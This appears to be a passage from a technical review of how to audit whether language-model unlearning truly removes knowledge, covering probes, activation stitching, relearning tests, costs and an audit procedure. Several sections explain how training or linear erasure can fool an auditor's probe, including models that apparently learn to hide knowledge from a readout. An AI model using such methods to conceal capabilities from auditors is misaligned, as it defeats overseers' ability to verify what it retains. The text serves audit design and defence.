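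Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the exercise with 20 metrics, including one of their own that resembles stitching with the unlearned model as the donor. They insert its activations into the original model at one layer, only at the tokens that predict the answer, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. They then do the same with a model retrained without the facts. If the drops at layer $l$ are $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$, the share of the knowledge erased there is

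$$E_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The final score is a weighted average over layers where the retrained model's activations make a noticeable difference.

This method separated taught from untaught models with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens. This comparison is the closest thing so far to a calibration of stitching. But the groups again included no models whose knowledge had been suppressed, so the result is little guide to how often the method would miss hidden knowledge.

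Lee and colleagues give an example of how the logit lens might miss retained knowledge. In a model trained to prefer "I don't know" answers, one fact appeared 80% erased when measured with the lens, but only 21% erased when measured by inserting the activations into the original model. They say unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the original model's later layers can decode but the fixed output matrix can't. That is plausible, although nobody has independently established how much of the fact this model retained.

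They also found that erasure can vary with the kind of question. One model trained with a similar method had an erasure score of 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and descriptions. An audit made up mostly of yes-or-no questions would have greatly overstated how much the model had forgotten.

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) calibrated 13 metrics on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and found AUROCs from 0.586 to 0.991. Two of the simplest metrics, accuracy on classification and fill-in-the-blank questions, reached only 0.604 and 0.626, so they could barely tell taught models from untaught ones even when nothing was hidden. Truth Ratio reached 0.814, compared with 0.95 in both text-only studies. A metric's accuracy on one model and dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

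In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used linear probes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, rather than whether a statement is true. They fit one probe to the original model's final hidden layer and another to the unlearned model's, and require the two to make the same predictions. They measure residual knowledge as the information, in bits, that both probes can supply.

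Models retrained without the data had almost no information about it, at 0.002 to 0.003 bits. Gradient ascent left 0.39 to 0.45 bits, and RMU left only 0.07 to 0.09, the lowest of the five methods tested. Kaleem's relearning test gave RMU the highest score of any unlearned model, so an auditor who read only one study would reach the opposite conclusion about RMU from an auditor who read only the other. The two studies used different models and facts, but their results are compatible because Kaleem's own linear probes found nothing after RMU.

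The estimates in bits are also imprecise. Under the definitions that Goel and colleagues use, residual knowledge and unlearned knowledge must add up to what the original model held, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. For their Llama model, the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. Errors of that size are comparable to many of the differences between methods. The estimates still carry some information about recovery. Across models, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, higher than that of a standard output-based measure.

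### Known misses of the three audit tests

The table lists the misses that researchers have counted and the causes they have identified, including those described in earlier sections.

| Test | Suppressed anchors missed | Other misses | Known causes | Models with 7 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 of 5 (0% to 52%), Kaleem | 6 of 6 ordinary unlearned models if relearning is the truth (54% to 100%), or 2 of 2 counting only clear cases (16% to 100%) | Knowledge in a form the probe can't read at the chosen layer; predicting letters instead of judging options; too few labels | No rate published |
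| Relearning test | 0 of 5 (0% to 52%), Kaleem | Individual cases, but no rate | Unsuitable learning rate or training length; rounding to 16 bits; a model too damaged to learn | No rate published |
| Stitching | No rate published | No rate published | A stitched model that breaks down; an edit too simple to undo the suppression | No rate published |

For large models, there are individual known misses but no miss rates. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that probes recovered no meaningful information from Zephyr-7B after RMU. Other tests described earlier, including a per-option probe, have recovered much of this model's accuracy, so the negative result probably reflects the probe's design. This adds another known miss, but one model treated with one method isn't enough to estimate a rate.

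Stitching has been harder to calibrate because its best-known error is a false positive, in which the donor model supplies the answer but the receiver is credited with it. It could also miss knowledge if the combined model stops working and an auditor counts its empty, repetitive or nonsensical responses as wrong answers. When Sharma and Trivedi stitched the activations of six base models into their chat-trained or instruction-trained versions, five of the six combinations still gave mostly coherent responses. But across the layers tested in Llama-2-7B, 52% of responses were degenerate in one of these ways.

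Kaleem's anchors could help to measure a miss rate for stitching, but only with the suppressed anchor as the donor. If the present anchor were the donor, a stitch at a frozen layer would change nothing, because the two models have identical activations there, and a stitch at a later layer would overwrite everything the suppressed anchor's frozen layers had computed. An experimenter could instead feed the suppressed and absent anchors' activations into the present anchor at the same layer, and count a miss whenever the suppressed anchor's activations recovered no more answers than the absent anchor's. The stitch would have to come after at least one retrained block, because an earlier stitch would reproduce the present anchor, and before the last block, so that the present anchor still had something to compute. Only two of the five suppressed anchors have such a layer, because the other three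 had only their last block retrained.

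## When removal was aimed at the probe itself

The misses counted so far were accidents, because nobody had trained those models to pass a probe. A developer who knows how the auditor will build the probe can fit the same probe and change the model until the probe no longer detects the capability. This takes no training if the probe is linear and reads a single layer, because a short formula removes everything that such a probe can use.

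### The equal-averages condition

Let $h$ be the activation vector at the chosen layer and $z$ the label, 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average of $h$ is the same for both labels. A constant guess gives every statement the same probability of being true.

Half of the proof rests on the convexity of the loss, a property that logistic loss and squared error share. The average loss over many scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average activations of true and false statements, $p$ for the share of true statements, and $\ell(s,z)$ for the loss when the probe gives the score $s$. Then

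$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot h+b,\,z)\big] \;\ge\; p\,\ell(w\cdot\mu_1+b,\,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(w\cdot\mu_0+b,\,0)$$

If $\mu_1=\mu_0$, the two scores on the right are equal, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, and no linear probe can achieve a lower loss.

The other half starts from the best constant guess, where all the probe's weights are zero. For logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights there is $p(1-p)(\mu_0-\mu_1)$. If the averages differ, this slope isn't zero, so a small step in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ gives a probe that beats the constant guess.

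A developer can therefore defeat every linear probe by making the averages equal. Let $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, let $\mu$ be the average over all statements, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed invertible. For a true-or-false label, the LEACE eraser is

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Putting $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ into the formula and subtracting gives $\delta-\delta=0$, so the two averages are now equal. Among all erasers that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It removes one of the 4,096 dimensions in the cricket model.

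The proof concerns averages over all possible statements, but a developer fits the eraser to a sample. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which defined this kind of guarantee earlier, leaves error bounds for finite samples to future work. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) found that some signal remains on held-out data. They limit the guarantee to the current activations and a stated family of classifiers.

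*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee also covers convex losses but not rankings. For example, every true statement could score 0 along some direction, while three quarters of the false statements score 1 and the rest score −3. True and false statements would then both average 0, but a false statement would outrank a true one 75% of the time. Logistic and ridge regression would miss this direction because their best weights are zero.

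### Two features that fix the answer

The standard example of information that a linear probe misses is exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two features agree. Suppose a model represents the captain named in a statement as +1 for Douglas Jardine and −1 for Percy Chapman, and the tour of Australia as +1 for 1932–33 and −1 for 1928–29.

| Statement | Captain | Tour | Label | Size of the sum |
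|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jardine led the 1932–33 tour | +1 | +1 | True | 2 |
| Chapman led the 1928–29 tour | −1 | −1 | True | 2 |
| Jardine led the 1928–29 tour | +1 | −1 | False | 0 |
| Chapman led the 1932–33 tour | −1 | +1 | False | 0 |

Both features average 0 among the true statements and 0 among the false ones, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero and guesses. Someone who drew the line by hand could still get three of the four right, by calling a statement true only if its features add up to more than 1. A network with two hidden units gets all four right. It computes

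$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)$$

which is the size of the sum, and calls the statement true if the result is above 1.

The example also shows the danger of nonlinear probes. Any model that can process the statements will represent the captain and the tour, whether or not it encodes who led which side. The small network learned the pairing from its four labels. It would also classify rewordings of the same statements correctly, which is another reason for the grouped split described earlier.

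### Why erasure at one layer may not last

Suppose a developer applies the eraser at layer 20 and the activations still contain the two features. The feed-forward step of layer 21 is nonlinear, so it can compute the size of their sum and add it to the residual stream. The averages then differ again, and a linear probe at layer 21 succeeds. Attention can also bring back information from tokens that the eraser did not change. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have altered.

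### Training against the probe's direction

*Probe-Geometry Alignment*, by Rupa and Andy, tests what happens when a developer trains a model against its own probe. The probe is meant to detect a trace of memorization. Language models can recite some texts, such as software licenses, almost word for word. For each such text, Rupa and Andy wrote a paraphrase of similar length and style that the model could not recite. They fitted a linear probe on all but one of the texts and tested whether it could tell the remaining text from its paraphrase.

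Subtracting the accuracy of a probe that separated two unmemorized paraphrases, to allow for differences in wording, left an average gap across layers of 35 percentage points on Pythia-70M, 19 on GPT-2 Medium and 30 on Mistral-7B. Memorization doesn't explain all of this gap, because a Pythia-70M with random weights also had a gap of 19 points on a slightly smaller set of texts, compared with 32 for the trained model. But the random model's gap disappeared by the last layer, while the trained model's was still 24 points, so the later layers give better evidence of memorization.

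Deleting the probe's direction at layer 4 of Pythia-70M cut the gap there from 64 points to 16, but the gap had partly recovered by layer 6. The model still recited the texts, with each token at most 11% less likely on average. So the probe's direction was not the main one the model used for recall.

Rupa and Andy then trained the model with a penalty on that direction at several layers:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N|A|}\sum_{d\in A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_d\cdot\big[h_d(m_i)-h_d(c_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

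Here $m_i$ is a memorized text, $c_i$ its paraphrase, $\hat w_d$ the probe's direction at layer $d$, and $A$ the set of layers. A second term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. Because the useful direction shifts during training, the probe was refitted every 25 steps on Pythia-70M.

Recall of memorized texts fell sharply, with the average token becoming about 26 times less likely on Pythia-70M and about 14 times less likely on Mistral-7B. On Pythia-70M, perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216. A new probe at that model's last layer scored 0%, misclassifying every held-out text.

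Rupa and Andy point out that when a probe scores 0%, reversing all its answers would make every one right. They therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy, and conclude that training reversed the signal without removing it. An auditor who expected 50% from a model without the knowledge might otherwise mistake 0% for thorough removal.

There is another possible explanation. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the activations for text $i$ and its paraphrase. If training makes these differences cancel across the whole set, then for any held-out text $j$

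$$\sum_{i\neq j}\Delta_i = -\Delta_j$$

and a probe that follows the average difference of the other texts must get text $j$ wrong. Reversing its answers works for these texts but might fail on a memorized text that played no part in the training. The sample is also tiny. Every last-layer accuracy in the main comparison of methods is a whole number of fourteenths, which suggests seven texts and seven paraphrases. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best layer, one shuffle in twenty scored 93% or more after the correction for sign. The 0% is not evidence of removal, but neither does it establish that a usable trace survived.

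Other probes detected more than the one used in training. The penalty applied only to the last token, and a linear probe on the average of all tokens still scored 91% to 96% in layers 3 to 5. Extending the penalty to that average lowered the linear probe's score to 55% to 57% and weakened recall further, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 79% at layer 3. On Mistral-7B, probing a layer outside the penalty still gave 88%.

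The study did not test whether fine-tuning restores the texts in models trained this way. It tested relearning only in a toy network edited in other ways, where the memorized secret came back within three training steps.

### A forecast of recovery becomes a training target

*Measure, Don't Optimize*, by Song, Liu and colleagues, did run that test, on models trained against a different internal readout. The readout, J-Access, needs no labeled examples to fit. It estimates which words an activation would lead the model to produce if the later layers behaved like a fixed matrix. At layer $l$, that matrix is the average derivative of a late layer's activations $h_T$ with respect to $h_l$:

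$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_l}\right],\qquad \text{token scores}=W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

$W_U$ is the model's output matrix and Norm is its final rescaling step. The prompts concern invented authors whom the model should have forgotten, and the measure uses only those for which the model does not output the author's name. A name counts as accessible if part of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer in a chosen band. The share of accessible names is then rescaled so that 0 is the level of a reference model and 1 is the level of the original model.

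Across 398 public models treated with eight unlearning methods, 85% scored above the reference level, and the median score was 0.69. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of these models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the reference model the same training and subtracted its gains.

Models with higher scores before fine-tuning tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and in fewer steps (−0.70). Among models treated with the same method, the correlation with recovery was 0.45, or 0.71 when the score also included a search for words from the answers. But among models that had passed an output test of forgetting, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18. An auditor most needs to rank these models, because the others have already failed that test.

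The score predicted which individual facts would return at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.504, compared with 0.582 for the answer's probability before the fine-tuning. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that training on a few of those facts reopens it. That would explain why a score for the whole model can forecast recovery but a score for one fact cannot.

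They then added the readout to the unlearning objective as a penalty. The table compares the results with those of two models treated with gradient difference. The erasure score is Lee and colleagues' score, described earlier, where 1 means complete erasure.

| Model | J-Access | Erasure score | Held-out facts revived by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
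| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Gradient difference, deep erasure | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow erasure | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more facts came back. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hide knowledge from the readout. The trend is consistent with that conclusion, but each setting had only three seeds, and general ability also fell from 0.53 to 0.47. The penalty also did not produce a model that could pass the audit, since a score of 0.55 is still far above the reference level. It is safer to conclude that developers who tune a model on this readout can improve its score while making the model easier to retrain.

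Training against a probe can also help. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested PARS, a method that adds a penalty to NPO based on stronger probes at several layers. Each probe started as a copy of the model's output matrix and was optimized against the current model to write out the forgotten answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had to forget a set of news articles. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a few of the articles, the score for word-for-word recall was 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with plain NPO. The original model scored 56.3. On questions about the articles, the scores were closer, at 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with plain NPO.

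PARS therefore slowed recovery but did not prevent it. On questions about invented authors, it did no better than NPO, with both scoring 20.4 after retraining. The paper's text overstates PARS's lead over SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. It reports reductions of 61% and 19%, but the scores in the results table give 35% and 10%.

### Certifying removal without a reference model

An auditor with a reference model could detect many of these tricks, but auditors often don't have one. Yang and Yeung tried to build a certificate that didn't need one. A model had to pass their output test, which compares forgotten facts with facts it was never taught, and its loss on the facts it was supposed to keep could be at most 0.5 nats. Finally, they taught the model the forgotten facts again and required its outputs on other material to end up within 0.5 nats of the original model's. They reasoned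 that relearning would undo a clean removal but would not repair any collateral damage.

Only 1 of 45 retrained reference models passed the same tests. The limits were too strict for the task. Even the original models, which had not undergone unlearning, missed the limit for kept facts in 41 of 45 cases. With limits based on the reference models, 38 of 820 unlearned models passed. But setting limits this way again requires reference models, and 29 of the 38 came from the model family whose retrained copies differed most from one another.

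Better limits can't solve the whole problem. Let $\tau$ be the loss a retrained model would have on the forgotten facts, and let $X$ be what the auditor observes without that model: how well the candidates have forgotten, the results of their round trips, and the original model's loss on never-taught facts. If two situations have the same $X$ but different $\tau$, any rule based on $X$ picks the same candidate in both. Under Yang and Yeung's assumptions, no candidate is right in both, so the rule fails in at least one of them. A reliable rule therefore exists only if $X$ determines $\tau$.

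Suppose two developers each delete the page that names the captain of the 1932–33 tour. One developer's remaining data never mentions the captain, while the other's includes a biography of Jardine from which a model could work out the answer. Retraining on the remaining data would give different results, even if the two audits look identical.

Yang and Yeung found such a case in TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors. The style of the other answers makes the forgotten answers partly predictable, so the retrained model had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 nats on them, compared with about 8 nats on never-taught questions. No unlearned model could show as little knowledge as the test required, and the test rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds.

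The theorem does not cover tests of a model's internals. In a toy experiment, Rupa and Andy used such a test to find a difference that did not show in the outputs. They trained a network that had memorized several secrets to imitate the outputs of one that had not. The trained network stopped producing the secrets, but their probe still scored 92% on it. Interpreting that score again required a reference, in this case the imitated network, on which the probe scored at most 66%.

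### Defenses and their price

Fitting a new probe to the finished model, as the cricket auditor already does, catches developers who have only moved the information to another direction. It works less well against a developer who refits the probe throughout training, as Rupa and Andy did.

The auditor should also check for reversed signals. In the cricket audit, this means counting how often the right option gets the lowest of the four probe scores, as well as how often it gets the highest. Splitting the 5% chance of a false alarm between the two counts raises the passing mark for a single layer from about 27.5% to 28% of the 800 questions. Reporting only the better of an accuracy and its reverse is riskier with small samples. In Rupa and Andy's simulations of a useless probe, the better figure averaged 66% with seven held-out texts and 57% with thirty.

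Secrecy helps when the developer has trained against only part of the model. The probe on averaged tokens and the untouched layer of Mistral-7B both exposed information that the penalized readout had missed. But a developer can penalize every layer and several ways of combining tokens, so secret questions are a better safeguard than a secret layer. They test whether the removal extends to facts that the developer did not train on. Yang and Yeung kept a sealed set of question wordings for their final check, used it once, and plan to publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Once the developer has seen a set of questions, it can't be reused for another audit. For a hazardous subject, writing new questions also requires specialists and secure storage.

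Nonlinear probes can find information even when the averages are equal, but they produce more false positives. Trying eight kinds of classifier at 32 layers takes 256 tests, and the simple correction for multiple tests raises the passing mark on 800 cricket questions only slightly, from 29.5% to about 30.4%. The larger risk is that a flexible probe learns the subject from its labels.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders that recovered hazardous biology content from an RMU model in which earlier linear probes had found almost none. But a decoder matrix that turns 4,096 activations into scores for 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, and they trained it on four fifths of the forget questions. It could therefore learn the typical vocabulary and form of the answers as well as read knowledge still in the model. Its score means little unless the same decoder, trained the same way,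 is also tested on a reference model.

An edit can also create the signal that a nonlinear probe detects. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes an eraser that uses each item's true label to remove all the linear information, and warns that this eraser can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. An auditor could then mistake a signal the eraser created for knowledge the model retained.

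An auditor can usefully compare linear and nonlinear probes on the same model. Wu and Wei found almost no difference between them on intact models. If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one on the audited model, but not on the original or the reference, the developer's training has probably changed how the model encodes the information. The auditor still has to find out whether the model can use it.

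Relearning tests that directly, and it exposed the models trained against J-Access. It takes more compute than a probe, and developers can train against it too. TAR did so, but it reduced the model's general ability. If an auditor runs both tests, the developer has to make the knowledge hard to read and hard to restore without ruining the model, which is much harder than equalizing two averages.

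## What each test costs

Adding a relearning test to a probe multiplies the auditor's computing by hundreds, but both tests need so little that the increase hardly matters. The reference model is the part of an audit that needs a lot of computing.

### From operations to seconds

A model does about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, because it multiplies a number by each weight and adds the product to a running sum. Training takes about 6, since working out how to change each weight costs twice as much as running the model. For $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens,

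$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2PT, \qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6PT$$

These formulas leave out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, which add little for short prompts.

The cricket model has 8 billion parameters. Allow 150 tokens a question, enough for four statements of about 37 tokens each. Recording activations for all 1,200 questions then takes

$$2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 150 \times 1{,}200 \approx 2.9\times10^{15}$$

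operations. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs and trains these models, needs about seven seconds for this at an assumed $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second. Loading the model's 16 gigabytes of weights may take longer. Fitting the probes adds almost nothing. Ridge regression on 200 labeled questions takes roughly $2\times10^{11}$ operations for all 32 layers, and even a thousand label shuffles cost less than 1% of the recording.

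A direct stitch takes as much compute as one ordinary pass, because each of the 32 layers runs once, in either the donor or the receiver. To try every layer, the auditor can run the donor once, keep its activations, and restart the receiver from each layer in turn. The receiver's partial runs add up to 15.5 full passes, so the whole sweep takes 16.5 passes, or about two minutes. Sharma and Trivedi used much less compute for their sweeps by running only 100 questions per layer.

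A relearning test on a grid like Proud and Fram's, with 20 settings and three seeds, would need 60 runs. If each run trained on 512 examples for three epochs (passes through the examples), it would take $1.1\times10^{16}$ operations, plus $2.9\times10^{15}$ to test the model on all 1,200 questions afterwards. The whole grid would take about 290 times as many operations as recording the activations and finish in 35 minutes. With Proud and Fram's actual mix of 8, 32, 128 and 512 examples, it would finish in about 16 minutes. Tests that require the model to write programs or explanations take longer, because it has to produce them one token at a time.

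The table also includes two larger jobs: a fine-tuning attack as long as the one that filtered models withstood, and a reference model trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The price of \$2 per GPU-hour comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models.

| Job on the 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 7 seconds | Less than 1 cent |
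| Direct stitch at every layer | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes | 7 cents |
| Fine-tuning grid, 60 runs | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 35 minutes | \$1.20 |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours | \$20 |
| Training a reference model | 2.6 × 10²² | 18,300 hours | \$37,000 |

Running the first four jobs on four models (the audited one, the original, a reference and a suppressed anchor) costs less than \$90 in computing. Training the reference costs over 400 times as much.

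### Do the formulas match real run times?

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) makes the same assumptions about operations, speed and price. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured 382 and 415 trillion operations a second per GPU for two model sizes, close to the assumed 400 trillion. The next table compares the estimates with GPU-hours from that paper, from O'Brien and colleagues, and from *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data.

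| Model | Training tokens | Estimated GPU-hours | Reported GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters (*LinMix*) | 32 billion | 133 | 233 |
| 4 billion (*LinMix*) | 80 billion | 1,330 | 1,700 |
| 1.7 billion (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | 100 billion | 710 | 790 |
| 3 billion (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | 500 billion | 6,250 | 6,300 |
| 6.9 billion (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion | 15,700 | 15,600 |

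The estimates are close for large runs but too low for small ones, partly because small models use the hardware less efficiently and partly because the model sizes are rounded. The near-perfect match in the last row is a coincidence. O'Brien and colleagues' software did 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of the assumed 6, because it repeated some calculations to save memory. But their GPUs also ran faster than assumed, at 558 trillion operations a second, and the two differences cancel out.

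Fine-tuning times are less certain. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks of 305 million tokens and report about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. The formula predicts just under 9 GPU-hours per attack and 35 for all four. This is almost exactly right if the 17 hours covered all four attacks, but if each attack took 17 hours, fine-tuning ran at a quarter of the assumed speed. It is therefore safer to allow four times as long for fine-tuning as the formula predicts.

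Memory can be a bigger obstacle than speed. Running the cricket model in 16-bit precision takes 16 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. Training all its weights in 32-bit precision with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-center GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so the auditor needs at least two. Arithmetic in 32-bit precision is also several times slower, so the grid could take hours instead of minutes.

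### The price of a reference model

The \$37,000 estimate is for a modest model. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP-bio and did not try to compete with the best models of that size. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report 246,513 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, including its first round of training on worked reasoning. That is about \$490,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. *Olmo 3* puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter version at \$2.75 million. A reference for a competitive model has to be about as capable as the model under audit, so it would cost roughly this much too.

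The developer can train a reference model more cheaply than anyone else. According to Morrison and colleagues, 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went to experiments, failed runs and other development, and the rest to the final runs. A developer has already paid for the development work and can repeat the final run without the relevant material. An outside auditor would have to reconstruct the recipe, and usually can't obtain the data.

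Filtering out the material also takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive filter used less than 1% as many operations as training one model. But they also report that a complete filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the time needed to train one model. Operation counts can therefore badly understate the GPU time taken by jobs that use the hardware inefficiently.

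One reference may not be enough, because retraining with a different random seed gives a different score. Yang and Yeung measured this variation in small language models by retraining the reference three times for one model in each of five families. In the typical family, the scores for nine out of ten facts differed by less than 0.93 nats between retrained copies, but in the noisiest family the figure was 2.92 nats. At about \$37,000 each, five references for the cricket model would cost \$183,000. The nineteen needed to keep false alarms to one in twenty would cost about \$700,000.

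The auditor can sometimes do without a reference. If the cricket probe scores about 25%, a model that never learned cricket would probably not do worse, so the auditor needs only the original model, to check that the probe can find the knowledge when it is there. But if the probe scores 40%, or fine-tuning raises accuracy to 40%, the auditor needs a reference to tell whether 40% is unusual. Kaleem's check for over-suppression needs the least computing of the tests, only a few seconds, but it also requires a never-taught model as a reference.

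### Cheaper references

The obvious way to save money is to train a smaller model without cricket. *LinMix* trained models with 30 million parameters in 0.2 GPU-hours and models with 100 million in 1.7. At the 1-billion-parameter rate in the table above, two matched models, one trained with cricket and one without, would cost about \$930. Most of the saving comes from shorter training rather than smaller size. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 530 GPU-hours to train a 70-million-parameter model and 5,700 to train a 1-billion-parameter one. It used older GPUs and the design of Pythia, a family of models usually trained on about 300 billion tokens.

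A small reference is also likely to set the baseline too low. An 8-billion-parameter model that was never trained on cricket is probably better at guessing from clues in the questions than a 1-billion-parameter one, so the auditor could mistake good guesses for retained knowledge. The auditor also can't simply scale up the difference between the small models, because Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widens as the models grow. Small matched models are more useful for checking that a test works than for judging a large model's score.

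Another option is to keep the subject out until late in training. Suppose the developer filters cricket from the first 500 billion tokens and adds it only in the last 50 billion. To make a reference model, the developer then repeats only that last stage without cricket, which takes about 1,700 GPU-hours and costs \$3,300. Five reference models would cost less than half as much as one full training run. However, the developer has to plan this before training starts. The model may also store facts learned late differently from facts learned throughout training, and the late ones may be easier to unlearn.

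Roland and colleagues' removable modules could provide references for several subjects from one training run. In their test with five combinations of subjects, this took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models. However, the modular model only approximates a filtered one. In an experiment on children's stories, a filtered model predicted one of the removed topics as well as a normal model would after 65% of its training, compared with 61% for the modular model. On the stories both were meant to learn, the filtered models averaged 96% and the modular model 94%. An auditor who used the modular model as the reference would therefore set the baseline slightly too low.

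When the test uses invented facts, training reference models takes very little compute. Kaleem trained the never-taught models on 540 short records for three or four epochs, using an ordinary processor for GPT-2 and one older GPU for Qwen3. Even at 20 tokens a record and four epochs, the same training would take about five seconds for the 8-billion-parameter cricket model, so twenty reference models would take less than two minutes. Yang and Yeung ran all their experiments, including 45 reference models and 820 unlearned ones, on a single 48-gigabyte GPU.

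Using invented facts makes this saving possible, but it also changes what the audit tests. The auditor teaches a copy of the model about fictional cricketers, and the developer applies the same unlearning procedure it used on cricket. The result shows whether the procedure can remove recently taught facts, not whether it removed the model's knowledge of cricket. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so a failure to remove them is more informative than a success. If the developer filtered the training data instead, the method can't test its claim because there is no unlearning procedure to apply.

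Some very simple models can be retrained exactly with little compute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from fixed, hand-designed features, in which the training data affects the weights only through stored sums and a few discrete choices. To delete an image, they subtract its contribution from the sums and recheck the choices that could change. In all 2,400 deletion requests they tested, this gave the same model as retraining, apart from rounding. The hand-designed version was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. A version built on a pretrained network reached 98%, but it could delete only the data used after pretraining. No comparable method exists for the knowledge a language model acquires in pretraining.

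The cheapest reference model is one that somebody else has already trained. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered models that an auditor can use without paying for training, but these cover only biology and are comparable only to models of similar size and training.

### Access, labels and staff time

An evaluator who lacks the necessary access can't run a test, even if it costs only a few cents. The table lists what each test needs, assuming the cricket questions already exist. The staff times are rough estimates for one experienced person.

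| Test | Labeled questions | Activations | Weights | Original model | Reference model | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | For testing only | No | No | No | Yes | Half a day |
| Linear probe | About 200 for fitting and at least 190 for testing | Read | No, if the developer records the activations | To check that the probe works | To interpret a score above guessing | One or two days |
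| Direct stitch | For testing only | Read and overwrite | Of both models, or control over how they run | Yes, usually as the donor | As a second receiver | Two or three days |
| Relearning test | From 8 to several hundred for training and at least 190 for testing | No | Yes, with permission to train them | To show what full recovery looks like | To separate recovery from new learning | About a week |

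The probe needs less access to the model than any other test except the comparison of answer probabilities. A developer who won't release the weights can record the activations and hand over a file of about 2.5 gigabytes. The auditor then has to trust that the file came from the model that users will get. Anyone can record the activations of an open-weight model, but the original model may still be private.

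Writing the questions costs more than any of the tests. At ten minutes each to write and check, 1,200 questions take 200 hours, or \$10,000 at \$50 an hour. A minimal set for the probe (200 questions for fitting and 190 for testing) takes 65 hours and costs about \$3,250. Specialists' fees would raise both figures for hazardous subjects. An auditor who needs fresh questions for every audit pays this each time, but can reuse one reference model for many audits of models from the same family.

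## An audit procedure from claim to verdict

One person can run all the tests in about two working weeks once the questions are written and the models are available. How useful the results are depends largely on what the auditor writes down before seeing any of them.

### Writing down the claim and the budget

Yoon and colleagues advise anyone reading an unlearning claim to look for the guarantee it makes and the baseline it uses. An auditor can ask the developer to put both in writing, including which of the four claims (no expression, no readout, no recovery or equivalence) the developer is making. A claim of no recovery also needs a budget. Proud and Fram define successful removal in a way that includes one:

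$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A(B),\; f\in\mathcal F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal A(B)$ is the set of attacks within budget $B$, $\mathcal F$ is a set of question formats, and "cast" rounds the weights to the precision at which users will run the model. $M_f$ is the model's score in format $f$. The condition holds if no attack within the budget raises the score above $\tau$ in any format. A separate condition limits the damage to other abilities.

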